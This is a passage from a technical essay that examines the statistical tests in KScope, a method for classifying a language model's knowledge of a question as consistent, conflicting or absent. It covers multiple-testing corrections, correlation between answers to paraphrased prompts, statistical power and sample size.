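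Testing three alternatives also gives three chances of a false positive. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold for each alternative becomes 0.05/3, or about 0.017, which corresponds to a G of 5.73. The example's G is well above 5.73, so KScope keeps Röntgen and Curie and drops Einstein.

Sometimes more than one alternative is significant. With counts of 70, 16 and 10, G is 27.6 if the option with 10 answers is left out of the tie and 13.5 if the option with 16 is left out. KScope then chooses the alternative with the lowest Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a measure that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

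BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

L is the likelihood and k is the number of quantities the hypothesis estimates from the data. All three alternatives have the same k and therefore the same penalty, so the one with the highest likelihood always has the lowest BIC. This is the alternative that leaves out the least common answer.

For three options, step 3 reduces to dropping the least common answer if its share is significantly below one third. With 96 valid answers, it is dropped if it appears 21 times or fewer. If it appears more often, no alternative is significant, and the knowledge counts as absent.

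### Step 4: does one of the two answers lead?

The last step uses only the answers "Röntgen" and "Curie", of which there are 84. The null hypothesis is that each name has a probability of 1/2 among them. There are two alternatives, one in which Röntgen is more probable and one in which Curie is, and KScope again rejects the one that the counts contradict. Since Röntgen leads by 46 to 38, the p-value is the probability of at least 46 heads in 84 flips of a fair coin:

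p = Σ C(84, k) / 2^84, summed over k from 46 to 84

This comes to 0.22, which is not significant, so both names stay in the estimated mode set. Because one of them is correct, the status is conflicting correct. If the model had answered "Curie" 46 times, "Einstein" 38 times and "Röntgen" 12 times, every p-value would be the same, but the status would be conflicting wrong.

Suppose twelve answers move from Curie to Röntgen, making the counts 58, 26 and 12, again with 4 refusals. Step 1 gives the same result as before. In step 2 the chi-square statistic rises to 34.75. In step 3 a tie between Röntgen and Einstein is now compatible with the estimates, because their average of 35 is above Curie's 26, but G for this alternative is only 1.7. The tie between Röntgen and Curie still has a G of 22.1, so the same two names reach step 4. The lead of 58 to 26 has a p-value below 0.001, so the status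 is consistent correct.

G is the same in both examples because the formula uses only the sum of the two leading counts, which is 84 each time. Only step 4 can separate conflicting knowledge from consistent knowledge, and a single answer can change the result. With 84 answers, a split of 50 to 34 gives a p-value of 0.051 and a conflicting status, while 51 to 33 gives 0.031 and a consistent status. A conflicting status therefore means that the test did not find a clear leader, but it does not show that the two answers are tied.

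Step 4 also makes false positives more likely than the 0.05 significance level implies. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, KScope tests whichever one happens to be ahead, so it can wrongly declare a leader up to 10% of the time. With 84 answers the rate is 6.3%, because the probability of a lead of at least 51 to 33 is 3.15% in each direction. Testing each direction at the 0.025 level would keep the error rate below 5%, but Xiao and colleagues mention a correction for multiple tests only in step 3.

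### What a significant result in step 3 means

Xiao and colleagues call step 3 a test for conflicting knowledge, but the result can be significant even when the model is not split between two answers. Suppose a model answers "Röntgen" 80 times, "Curie" 10 times and "Einstein" 10 times. Röntgen is clearly ahead, yet the alternative in which Röntgen and Curie are tied has a G of 29.9, higher than in the example of real conflict. The alternative in which Röntgen and Einstein are tied has the same G.

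Both alternatives do well because the test compares them only with uniform guessing. Counts of 80 and 10 would be extremely unlikely if Röntgen and Curie each had a probability of 0.45, but even less likely if all three names had a probability of one third. The two alternatives also have the same BIC, so it can't be used to choose between them. The choice doesn't affect the status, because in step 4 Röntgen leads each of the other names by 80 to 10, which makes the status consistent correct.

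The opposite problem is more serious, because a model that clearly favours one answer can still fail step 3. Suppose the counts are 48, 24 and 24, with 4 refusals. The chi-square statistic is 12, with a p-value of about 0.002, so step 2 rules out uniform guessing. In step 3, however, leaving out either of the less common answers gives a G of only 3.2, which is not significant even without the Bonferroni correction. The rules in the table therefore classify the knowledge as absent, even though the model answers Röntgen twice as often as either of the other names.

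This happens because none of the alternatives in step 3 describes one answer leading two tied ones. KScope can compare the leader with one trailing answer only after dropping the other, and neither is rare enough to drop when each was given 24 times. A direct comparison between 48 and 24 would have a p-value of about 0.003.

As a result, a larger lead can produce a weaker label. The tests assign consistent knowledge to counts of 51, 33 and 12, where the first answer is 18 ahead of the second, but absent knowledge to counts of 48, 24 and 24, where the first answer is 24 ahead. By the definitions in the previous section, a model whose probabilities matched either set of counts would have consistent knowledge, because a single answer is the most probable. Adding an alternative to step 3 in which one option is above two tied ones would cover the missing case.

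### More than three options

For longer lists of options, Xiao and colleagues repeat step 3. In their slides, Xiao and colleagues specify that each repetition removes one low-probability answer from the mode set. For d options, the natural extension is to test d alternatives, each of which leaves one option out and treats all the others as tied above it. If the option left out has n_k answers, the statistic becomes

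G = 2 [(n − n_k) ln(d(n − n_k) / ((d − 1)n)) + n_k ln(d n_k / n)]

Suppose the question about the Nobel Prize has Max Planck as a fourth option, and the counts are 45 for Röntgen, 40 for Curie, 10 for Einstein and 5 for Planck. Uniform guessing would give each option 25 answers on average, and the chi-square test rejects it with a statistic of 50. In the first round of step 3, G is 28.8 for leaving out Planck and 14.5 for leaving out Einstein. Both are significant at the corrected level of 0.05/4, but leaving out Planck gives the lower BIC, so the procedure removes Planck first.

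Three options remain in the second round. If this round uses only the 95 answers that name one of them, as step 4 uses only the answers that name one of the last two, G for leaving out Einstein is 27.0. Röntgen and Curie then reach step 4, where a lead of 45 to 40 has a p-value of 0.33, so the status is conflicting correct.

The extension needs another rule for ties between more than two answers. With counts of 32, 30, 30 and 8, the first round removes the last option and the second removes none. In the table for three options, a non-significant result in step 3 gives the status "absent". But a mode set with three of the four options is conflicting by definition, so the outcome of a non-significant round should depend on whether an earlier round removed an option. Xiao and colleagues don't cover this case, and they describe step 3 as always leaving two answers.

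Longer lists also require many more tests. Narrowing ten options to two takes eight rounds, with up to 52 alternatives to test. The Bonferroni correction, as described, covers only the alternatives within one application of step 3, so errors can still accumulate across rounds.

### Free-form answers

For a free-form question, Xiao and colleagues group the responses by meaning and treat each group as one option. For example, "Wilhelm Röntgen" and "the German physicist who discovered X-rays" would belong in the same group. The tests then proceed as before.

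The first version of the KScope paper reports experiments only on questions with three options, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the amount of computation required. Their later NeurIPS 2025 slides add a free-form test on HotpotQA, in which a language model, gemma-2-9b-it, groups the responses. Xiao and colleagues found that without options or a supporting passage, the Gemma models often refused to answer, so the test assigned them the status of absent knowledge more often. The Llama and Qwen models mostly showed the opposite trend.

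The status now depends on the grouping as well as on the model. Suppose a model names Röntgen 90 times and Curie 10 times, but the grouping puts 48 "Wilhelm Röntgen" responses in one group and 42 "W. C. Roentgen" responses in another. Step 3 would drop Curie, and step 4 would find no significant difference between 48 and 42. The tests would then assign the status of conflicting knowledge instead of consistent knowledge because of a difference in spelling. Merging two different answers by mistake could cause the opposite error.

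The definition of an invalid response also changes. With fixed options, a made-up name is invalid because it isn't on the list. If every answer forms or joins a group, a made-up name becomes part of the support set, and only refusals and other responses without an answer are invalid. A model that makes up a different name each time would then pass step 1, and its knowledge would be classified as absent only because step 2 could not rule out uniform guessing.

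If all hundred responses have the same meaning, they form one group. The mode set then contains a single answer, which makes the knowledge consistent, but it also contains the whole support set, which makes the knowledge absent. Step 2 can't resolve this because a uniform distribution over one option fits perfectly, so the test can never be significant. Followed literally, the procedure would label the model's knowledge absent even though its answers couldn't be more stable. Software that applies KScope to free-form answers needs a special rule for this case.

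A different difficulty is that many rare answers can make an exact test impractical to compute. Suppose a model answers "Röntgen" 60 times and gives 40 other names once each. An exact multinomial test on these 41 groups would have to consider about 10^35 possible results, so in practice a tester would estimate the p-value by simulation. The p-value would be tiny because Röntgen is far ahead of every other name, and the question would go on to step 3.

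Suppose a model answers Röntgen 60 times out of 100 and gives 40 other names once each. Uniform guessing among the 41 names would produce an average of 2.4 answers for each, so a name that appears once is hardly rarer than expected. Leaving out one such name gives a G of 1.1, far too low to be significant. The procedure therefore can't remove any name, and step 3 would classify the knowledge as absent despite the model's clear preference for Röntgen. Removing several rare answers together, or comparing the most common answer directly with the second most common, would avoid this result.

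## Are the tests valid when answers are not independent?

The calculations in the previous section treated a model's hundred responses as independent. The binomial and multinomial formulas require this, and also that every response come from the same fixed probabilities. KScope's responses may not meet these conditions, because they answer 20 paraphrases, with about five responses to each, and the wording can change the probabilities.

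Repeated responses to a single wording are independent, like coin flips, because each one comes from fresh random draws. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, assume the same about repeated attempts at a coding problem, and note that the assumption would fail if a provider stored responses and reused them.

Answers may not be independent when a tester pools several wordings of a question. Suppose a model names Röntgen 80% of the time when asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, but only 30% of the time when asked which physicist was first honoured with a Nobel. If a tester who doesn't know these percentages gets "Curie" from one wording, they can infer that this wording probably favours Curie, so the next answer to it is more likely to be "Curie" too. Two answers to the same wording therefore tend to match more often than two answers to different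 wordings.

### How much a hundred answers are worth

To keep the algebra short, consider only the answers "Röntgen" and "Curie", and count each "Röntgen" as 1 and each "Curie" as 0. Let p_j be the probability of "Röntgen" under wording j, and p its average over all wordings. One answer to a randomly chosen wording has variance p(1 − p). Two answers to the same wording have the same p_j, so their covariance is the variance of p_j. The intraclass correlation is the ratio of the two:

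ρ = Var(p_j) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if each wording always produces the same answer.

Now suppose a tester collects m answers to each of k wordings, or n = km in total. For a single wording, the variance of the number of "Röntgen" answers has two parts. The m answers contribute p(1 − p) each, and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers contribute ρp(1 − p) each:

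m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the wordings are independent, the variance for all k is k times the variance for one, or n p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If all n answers were independent, it would be n p(1 − p). The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys that sample several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

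With 20 wordings, five answers per wording and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 answers carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. More answers to the same wordings would add little, because the effective sample size approaches k/ρ as m grows. Here that limit is 20/0.5 = 40.

When ρ is 0.5, the wording strongly affects the answer. If the two names are equally common on average and the p_j follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1), about 41% of the wordings produce one name or the other more than 90% of the time. When ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation of p_j is only 0.16, so most wordings produce "Röntgen" between about a third and two thirds of the time.

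Suppose the hundred responses are 52 for Röntgen, 32 for Curie, 12 for Einstein and 4 refusals. If they are independent, step 4 gives a p-value of 0.019 and the status is consistent correct. In a normal approximation, 52 is (52 − 42)/√21 = 2.18 standard deviations above an even split. A design effect of 3 makes the standard deviation √3 times as large, which reduces 2.18 to 1.26 and raises the p-value to about 0.10. The status then becomes conflicting correct. (With Einstein and the refusals left out, only 4.2 answers per wording remain on average, so the design effect is nearer 2.6 and the p-value nearer 0.09. The status is the same.)

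In this example, the results of steps 2 and 3 remain significant after correcting for dependence between answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, uses a Rao-Scott correction when comparing prompts. In its simplest form, this correction divides a chi-square statistic by the design effect. The chi-square statistic in step 2 falls from 25 to 8.3, still above the threshold of 5.99. Dividing G in step 3 by the design effect reduces it from 22.1 to 7.4, also above its threshold of 5.73.

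### Which wordings the result is about

These corrections assume that the tester wants to know how the model answers the question in general. The 20 wordings are then a sample, and another 20 might have given a different result. But a tester might care only about these 20, for example because an app always asks the question in one of these forms. Differences between the 20 are then not a source of error, because the tester isn't using them to draw conclusions about other wordings.

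If the tester collects the same number of answers to each of the 20 wordings, the only randomness left is in the answers to each wording. The variance per answer is then the average of p_j(1 − p_j), which is p(1 − p) − Var(p_j) = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). This is smaller than the variance used in the ordinary test. With ρ = 0.5 it is half as large, so the lead of 52 to 32 becomes 3.09 standard deviations and the p-value falls to about 0.001.

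The table shows how the p-value for 52 to 32 depends on ρ and on the choice of population. It assumes five answers per wording. All p-values use the normal approximation except those in the first row.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective size of 100 answers | p-value if the wordings are a sample | p-value if only these wordings matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
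| 0.25 | 2 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 25 | 0.14 | below 0.0001 |

The ordinary test overstates certainty in one case and understates it in the other. If the tester instead picked one of the 20 wordings at random for every response, the responses would be independent draws from the average distribution of the 20. The ordinary test would then be exactly right for those 20 wordings, but it would still overstate certainty about wordings in general.

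Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 coding problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. An interval that treated all the runs with one prompt as independent was typically 2.05 times too narrow for predicting scores on new problems, but 1.96 times too wide for the score on the original 99 problems.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats prompts as fixed settings of the experiment, while *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats paraphrases as random draws that are independent given the original question. Either choice can be valid, but an analysis that holds the wordings fixed does not support a conclusion about all wordings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains that experimental psychologists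 call a similar mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, which is treating the stimuli used in an experiment as if they were the only ones of interest.

For KScope, it makes more sense to treat the wordings as a sample of possible wordings. Xiao and colleagues use paraphrases to make the result depend less on wording, and a status that applied only to 20 particular sentences would not do that.

Treating the wordings as a sample also requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two would not change the probabilities of the possible results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires exchangeable prompts to measure the same thing, with the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. KScope's template keeps the answer format and the instruction to reason the same, so the main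 remaining condition is that the paraphrases keep the question's meaning. Even then, the result extends only to wordings that the same paraphrasing method might produce, and people may ask in ways that it never would.

### How strong the correlation is

Research on correlated test results for language models has mostly dealt with groups of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended clustered standard errors for reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. These add a term for every pair of scores in the same group, so the standard error is larger when scores within a group rise and fall together. Clustering raised the standard error on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. Miller also warned against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent.

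Later studies measured the correlation between repeated answers:

| Study | What the model did repeatedly | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Solve the same coding problem | 0.59–0.95 |
| Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Judge whether the same response matched a reference answer | 0.50–0.93 |
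| *Who Gets Named* | Answer the same prompt, with four models pooled | 0.26 |

Dependence between answers can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Zhang and Martinez collected ten ratings of each item from seven models and found that the ten were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. In *Who Gets Named*, 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were equivalent to 407 independent answers.

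But these correlations should not be used as ρ for KScope. They are calculated across different questions, so they are high partly because some questions are harder than others. Zhou and colleagues found that about 80% of problems were solved either in all five runs or in none. KScope's hundred responses all concern the same question, and only the effect of that question's wording can make them correlated. Zhou and colleagues also mostly used a temperature of 0.3, and Zhang and Martinez used 0.7, while KScope uses 1, which lets answers to the same wording vary more.

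Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, come closer to what KScope needs. They reword a request by translating it through several languages and back into English. They then divide the variance of the responses into parts due to what the user wants, how the user phrases it, and the randomness that remains when the prompt is fixed. For a single question the first part disappears, and ρ is the phrasing part divided by the sum of the phrasing and randomness parts. However, their tasks concern health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning, not factual recall. They also found that larger models could be more sensitive to phrasing, so ρ may not be small for a capable model.

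Other results suggest that the effect of wording varies from small to large. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models answered 30 open-ended prompts and four paraphrases of each. The average similarity score was 0.821 for two responses to the same wording and 0.781 for responses to different paraphrases. This suggests a modest effect, though a similarity score for long texts can't be converted into ρ. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) used 20 equivalent prompts to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across these prompts.

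Messing found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. But a prompt can make a model more accurate on one question and less accurate on another, and these changes cancel out in the average even though each still affects the status of its question.

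None of these studies estimates ρ for paraphrases of a single factual question, so the value of 0.5 is only an illustration. A smaller value can also change a status, because if the wordings are a sample, the lead of 52 to 32 stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.2.

### Correcting for the wording

KScope's own data can show how strong the correlation is. Suppose 50 responses name Röntgen and the other 50 name Curie. If the responses were independent, Röntgen's share of the five answers to each wording would have a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05. If the 20 observed shares have a variance of 0.15 instead, the design effect is 0.15/0.05 = 3, which gives ρ = 0.5.

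Twenty wordings give only a rough estimate of this variance. If the shares were normally distributed, an observed design effect of 3 would be compatible with any true value from about 1.7 to the maximum of 5. A tester with thousands of questions can get a steadier estimate by averaging over them, as long as ρ doesn't differ too much between questions.

The correlation ρ also distinguishes two kinds of conflict that give similar pooled counts. A model may answer "Röntgen" about half the time and "Curie" the other half under every wording, or it may always answer "Röntgen" to half of the wordings and "Curie" to the rest. Both produce about 50 answers for each name, but ρ is close to 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Xiao and colleagues would assign the same status to both.

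The tester can correct for this dependence without estimating ρ by resampling whole paraphrases, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The tester draws 20 wordings at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the answers to each wording drawn. The tester calculates Röntgen's lead over Curie in this new set, repeats the process several thousand times, and checks whether the middle 95% of the leads includes zero. If it does, the data don't establish a leader. Zhou and colleagues recommend the same approach for coding benchmarks, with problems in place of paraphrases.

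Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this correction on data arranged like KScope's. The test repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems, five from each of 20 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's true average score only 69% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 93%. With ten problems from each of only ten templates, the figures were 51% for ordinary intervals and 85% for resampled ones, because ten templates are too few to capture the variation between templates. The intraclass correlation within templates was about 0.74, so ordinary intervals should do better if the choice of paraphrase affects answers less than the choice of template did here.

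Qiu also found that widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect brought the success rate to between 93% and 98%, even with ten templates. Qiu estimated ρ from separate questions, which supplied the information that a small set of templates lacked. For KScope, the equivalent would be to estimate ρ on one group of questions and use it to correct the tests on another.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that intervals based on the normal approximation can be too narrow in small samples, even when answers are independent. In simulations with 100 independent answers, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained it too rarely when there was little data. KScope's exact tests don't rely on a normal approximation, but correlated answers can still make them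 invalid.

A hierarchical model handles the correlation more directly. It gives each wording its own probabilities and treats these as draws from a common distribution. For two answers, a standard version is the beta-binomial model:

p_j ~ Beta(μs, (1 − μ)s), where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

Here μ is the average probability of "Röntgen", and the number of "Röntgen" answers to wording j is binomial with probability p_j. To decide whether Röntgen leads Curie overall, the tester checks whether the data rule out μ = 0.5. The Dirichlet-multinomial model does the same for three or more answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the beta-binomial model over putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, because the design effect corrects the variance but not the whole distribution.

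The choice of statistical model made a large difference when Zhang and Martinez estimated, without using human labels, how often language models accepted a wrong response as correct. The 95% intervals from a binomial model contained the rate computed from human labels in none of 42 settings. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 90% of the settings on the easier half of the benchmark and 57% on the harder half. Most of the failures on the harder half came from language models that accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones, which the beta-binomial model could not represent. KScope doesn't have this problem, because it works from the observed answers and needs no hidden labels.

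The simplest solution is to avoid repeating any wording. With 100 paraphrases and one response to each, m is 1 and the design effect disappears, so the ordinary tests are valid for the population the paraphrases come from. However, the tester then needs 100 paraphrases that all preserve the meaning, and can no longer estimate ρ. As a compromise, the tester could ask each of 50 paraphrases twice, which halves the number of paraphrases needed and still allows an estimate of ρ.

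### How errors combine across the four steps

The 0.05 significance level in each test limits only the probability of a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. It doesn't mean that 95% of the final statuses are correct, because KScope sometimes continues after a result that is not significant. For example, a model that gives invalid responses 60% of the time still has a 38% chance of passing step 1, even if its responses are independent. The later steps then assign a status based on a minority of the responses, and no error rate in the procedure limits how often this happens.

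KScope keeps some guarantees if the responses are independent. A model that picks uniformly among the options can receive a status other than absent only if steps 2 and 3 both give a false positive, so the probability of such a status is at most 5%. For a model tied between two answers, the probability of a consistent status is at most 10%, as calculated earlier for step 4.

The next table compares the error rates for independent answers with those for ρ = 0.5. It uses normal approximations for the correlated case and treats the wordings as a sample. It assumes 100 responses, and the second row assumes 96 valid answers, while the third assumes 84 answers in step 4.

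| True situation, averaged over wordings | Wrong result | Independent answers | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the responses are invalid | Absent at step 1 | 4% | 16% |
| All three options are equally probable | Conflicting or consistent | 3% | About 25% |
| Two options are tied and the third is rare | Consistent | 6% | About 25% |

A correlation this strong would therefore make KScope report many preferences that another set of paraphrases might not reproduce.

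KScope also uses the same answers to choose the two options for step 4 and to compare them, which can produce too many false positives. For example, if someone flips 20 fair coins ten times each, picks the one with the most heads and tests it using the same flips, the result will often look significant.

With three options and independent answers, however, choosing the pair this way does very little harm. KScope drops Einstein because his count is low. Given the total number of answers that name Röntgen or Curie, Einstein's count provides no information about how those answers divide between the two. If Röntgen and Curie are equally likely and both are far ahead of Einstein, 84 answers naming one or the other will split like 84 flips of a fair coin. Step 2 does depend slightly on the split, because an uneven split makes uniform guessing less plausible, but a question that passes step 3 nearly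 always passes step 2.

Using the same data to choose the leading answers and to compare them is riskier when answers are free-form. The responses then determine which options exist, and KScope may narrow down dozens of options over many rounds. A tester could instead use half of the data to group the answers and choose the two leading ones, and the other half to compare those two.

All answers to a paraphrase should go into the same half of the split. If three go into one half and two into the other, a preference caused by that wording appears in both. Qiu had a similar problem when he split mathematics templates within each difficulty level. The same question had templates at several levels, so of the roughly 35 original questions behind the first set of templates, between 28 and 37 in each split also appeared in the second set. He then split the data by original question. For KScope, a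 split would leave only ten wordings for the final comparison, so it is worthwhile mainly when there are many options to choose from.

### Testing thousands of questions

Xiao and colleagues assign about 305,000 statuses and don't describe any correction for testing so many questions. Their error rates therefore apply to each question separately and don't measure how many of the reported statuses are wrong.

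The share of consistent statuses that are wrong also depends on how common ties are. Suppose a model is tied between two answers on 900 of 1,000 questions and has a clear leader on the other 100, all of which the tests detect. With an error rate of 6.3%, about 57 of the ties will count as consistent, so 57 of the 157 consistent statuses (36%) will be wrong. If the model instead has 100 ties and 900 clear leaders, about 6 of the 906 consistent statuses (less than 1%) will be wrong. With the 25% error rate for correlated answers, these shares rise to 69% and 3%.

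Testing more questions doesn't make these errors cancel out, because they all misclassify ties as consistent knowledge. Xiao and colleagues report that models have consistent knowledge more often than conflicting knowledge. Correlated answers would push the results in this direction, but we can't tell by how much without an estimate of ρ.

A tester who wants to limit the share of false claims can control the false discovery rate, which here is the expected proportion of ties among the questions said to have a leader. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. If N questions reach step 4, the tester sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which

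p_(i) ≤ 0.05 × i/N

The tester then accepts a leader for that question and for every question before it in the list. With 1,000 questions, a single result needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less to qualify by itself. If 400 questions have p-values of 0.02 or less, all 400 qualify, because 0.05 × 400/1,000 = 0.02. The expected share of false leaders among the accepted leaders is at most 5% if the questions are independent and the p-values are valid.

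The tester therefore has to use two-sided p-values (allowing for a lead by either answer) and correct them for the wording before sorting them, because the procedure can't fix p-values that are too small to begin with. The procedure also doesn't limit how often the test misses a clear leader. Some questions that don't qualify may have one, and a stricter threshold makes such misses more common.

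## How many answers are needed, and what does a non-significant result show?

When a test result is non-significant, KScope still assigns a status, which is "absent" at step 2 and "conflicting" at step 4. But the result may be non-significant only because there were too few answers, as with the coin that came up heads eight times in ten. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that a non-significant result cannot establish that two quantities are equivalent.

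### The same proportions with more answers

The table multiplies two sets of counts from the earlier examples by four. As before, the calculations treat the answers as independent.

| Röntgen, Curie, Einstein, refusals | Status with 100 responses | The same proportions in 400 responses | Status with 400 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 38, 12, 4 | Conflicting correct (p = 0.22 at step 4) | 184, 152, 48, 16 | Consistent correct (p = 0.045 at step 4) |
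| 40, 30, 26, 4 | Absent (p = 0.20 at step 2) | 160, 120, 104, 16 | Consistent correct (p = 0.01 at step 4) |

In the first row, about 340 answers naming Röntgen or Curie are enough to change the classification from a conflict to a stable preference. In the second, the classification changes from no knowledge to consistent correct knowledge, although the model gives each answer at the same rate as before.

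Refusals can also change the status, because they reduce the number of valid answers. If a model answers "Röntgen" 52 times, "Curie" 34 times and "Einstein" 14 times, step 4 gives a p-value of 0.03 and the status is consistent correct. If it instead refuses 50 times and splits the other 50 responses in the same proportions (26, 17 and 7), the p-value is 0.11 and the status is conflicting correct.

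Xiao and colleagues' definitions have a deeper problem, which is that they require exact ties between the probabilities of answers. An answer's probability is a sum over a huge number of possible texts, and two such sums need not be exactly equal. If exact ties practically never occur, nearly every answer distribution has a single most probable answer, so nearly all knowledge is consistent under these definitions. Given enough responses, their tests would give the same result, except on questions where most responses are invalid.

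Whether a model's knowledge is classed as conflicting therefore depends partly on the sample size. The classification still tells us something, because a hundred responses would probably have revealed a very large lead for one answer.

### How large a lead the tests can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when it exists. With 84 answers at step 4, the smallest significant lead is 51 to 33. The next table shows how often Röntgen would get at least 51 answers for different true probabilities. Each probability is given as the average split of 84 answers it would produce.

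| Average split between Röntgen and Curie | Probability that step 4 finds Röntgen ahead |
|---|---|
| 42 to 42 | 3% |
| 46 to 38 | 16% |
| 51 to 33 | 54% |
| 54 to 30 | 79% |
| 58 to 26 | 96% |

Researchers often design experiments to have 80% power, which here requires a true split of about 54 to 30. A model that really favours Röntgen by 46 to 38 would be classified as conflicting about five times out of six.

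Smaller leads take many more answers to detect. For a power of 80%, a 60:40 split takes about 150 answers that name one of the two leaders, a 55:45 split about 620, and a 51:49 split about 15,500. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) prove in *CITE* that, for any procedure with a guaranteed error rate, the number of answers needed in the worst case grows with the inverse square of the lead.

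The same relationship appears in a bound for simply picking the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer is the most probable one and leads the next by Δ. According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the probability that another answer wins a vote among b independent answers is at most

(m − 1) exp(−bΔ²/2)

where m is the number of possible answers. With three options, a lead of 30 percentage points and 100 answers, this is about 2%. With a lead of eight points, the tester would need about 1,150 answers to bring the bound down to 5%.

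### Why stable labels can be wrong

In Xiao and colleagues' trial with Llama-8B on Hemonc, the labels settled at about 100 responses and 20 paraphrases. The trial measured only whether a few more responses would change the labels. Labels can also stay the same because a test with low power keeps missing the same lead.

A model whose true probabilities match the earlier counts of 46, 38, 12 and 4 is labelled "conflicting" about 84% of the time with 100 responses and about 80% with 120. Adding 20 responses would therefore change few labels, even though the correct status under the definitions is "consistent". If the larger sample includes the smaller one, the two labels agree even more often, because they are based mostly on the same data.

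The result may not carry over to other models and datasets either. Labels settle early when the top answer to most questions leads by a wide margin or a very small one. On a dataset with many moderate leads, labels could keep changing well beyond 100 responses.

A more demanding check would collect several thousand responses to each of a few hundred questions, using new paraphrases, and count how often the status based on 100 responses matches the status based on the large sample. The tester would first have to decide how small a lead still counts as a tie. Otherwise, even small leads would be significant in the large sample, and almost every question would be classed as consistent.

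### When no answer is correct

The claim that a model doesn't know something raises a similar problem. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, had to judge this for thousands of questions to train models to answer in line with what they know. They collected six responses to each question at temperature 0.2, with a different solved example before the question each time. They counted the model as having the knowledge if at least one response was correct, and as lacking it otherwise.

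Their justification is that a model that has the knowledge should answer correctly at least half the time. The probability of six wrong answers in a row would then be at most 0.5^6, or 0.016, which is below the 0.05 significance level. Five wrong answers would already be enough, at 0.031. If the responses are independent, six wrong answers are a valid reason to reject a success probability of 0.5 or more. But the conclusion that the model "does not know" depends entirely on the assumption that knowledge produces correct answers at least half the time. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 12% chance of failing six times in a row, and one that is right 10% of the time has a 53% chance.

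The low temperature makes this more likely. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and each answer is a single token. Sampling at temperature 0.2 divides the scores by 0.2, which raises the ratio between the two probabilities to the fifth power and reduces the probability of the correct answer to about 12%. The chance of six wrong answers then rises from 5% to 48%, even though the model is the same.

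A more informative report would give the highest success probability that the data can't exclude. If all n answers are wrong, the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent answers, none correct | 95% upper bound on the probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If none of n independent answers is correct, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a correct answer is about 3/n for large n. Even a thousand failures don't show that the probability is zero. A model that gives the right answer once in 400 attempts on average has an 8% chance of never giving it in 1,000. The bound is higher if the answers are correlated. For example, 100 answers that carry as much information as 33 independent ones give an upper bound of about 9%.

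When every answer is wrong, the standard formula for a confidence interval hides the uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, whether there were six answers or a thousand. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, both of which keep a sensible width. An exact interval is also valid, though usually wider than necessary.

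Dong, Wu and colleagues also repeated their training on Llama-3-8B with labels based on 8, 10 and 12 responses, and concluded that six were enough. But average truthfulness on their three main datasets rose from 45.7% with six responses to 48.8% with 12. (Truthfulness is the share of questions on which the trained model answers correctly when it has the knowledge or refuses when it lacks it.) Even good training results would show only that the labels are useful for training, and such labels could be wrong about many individual questions.

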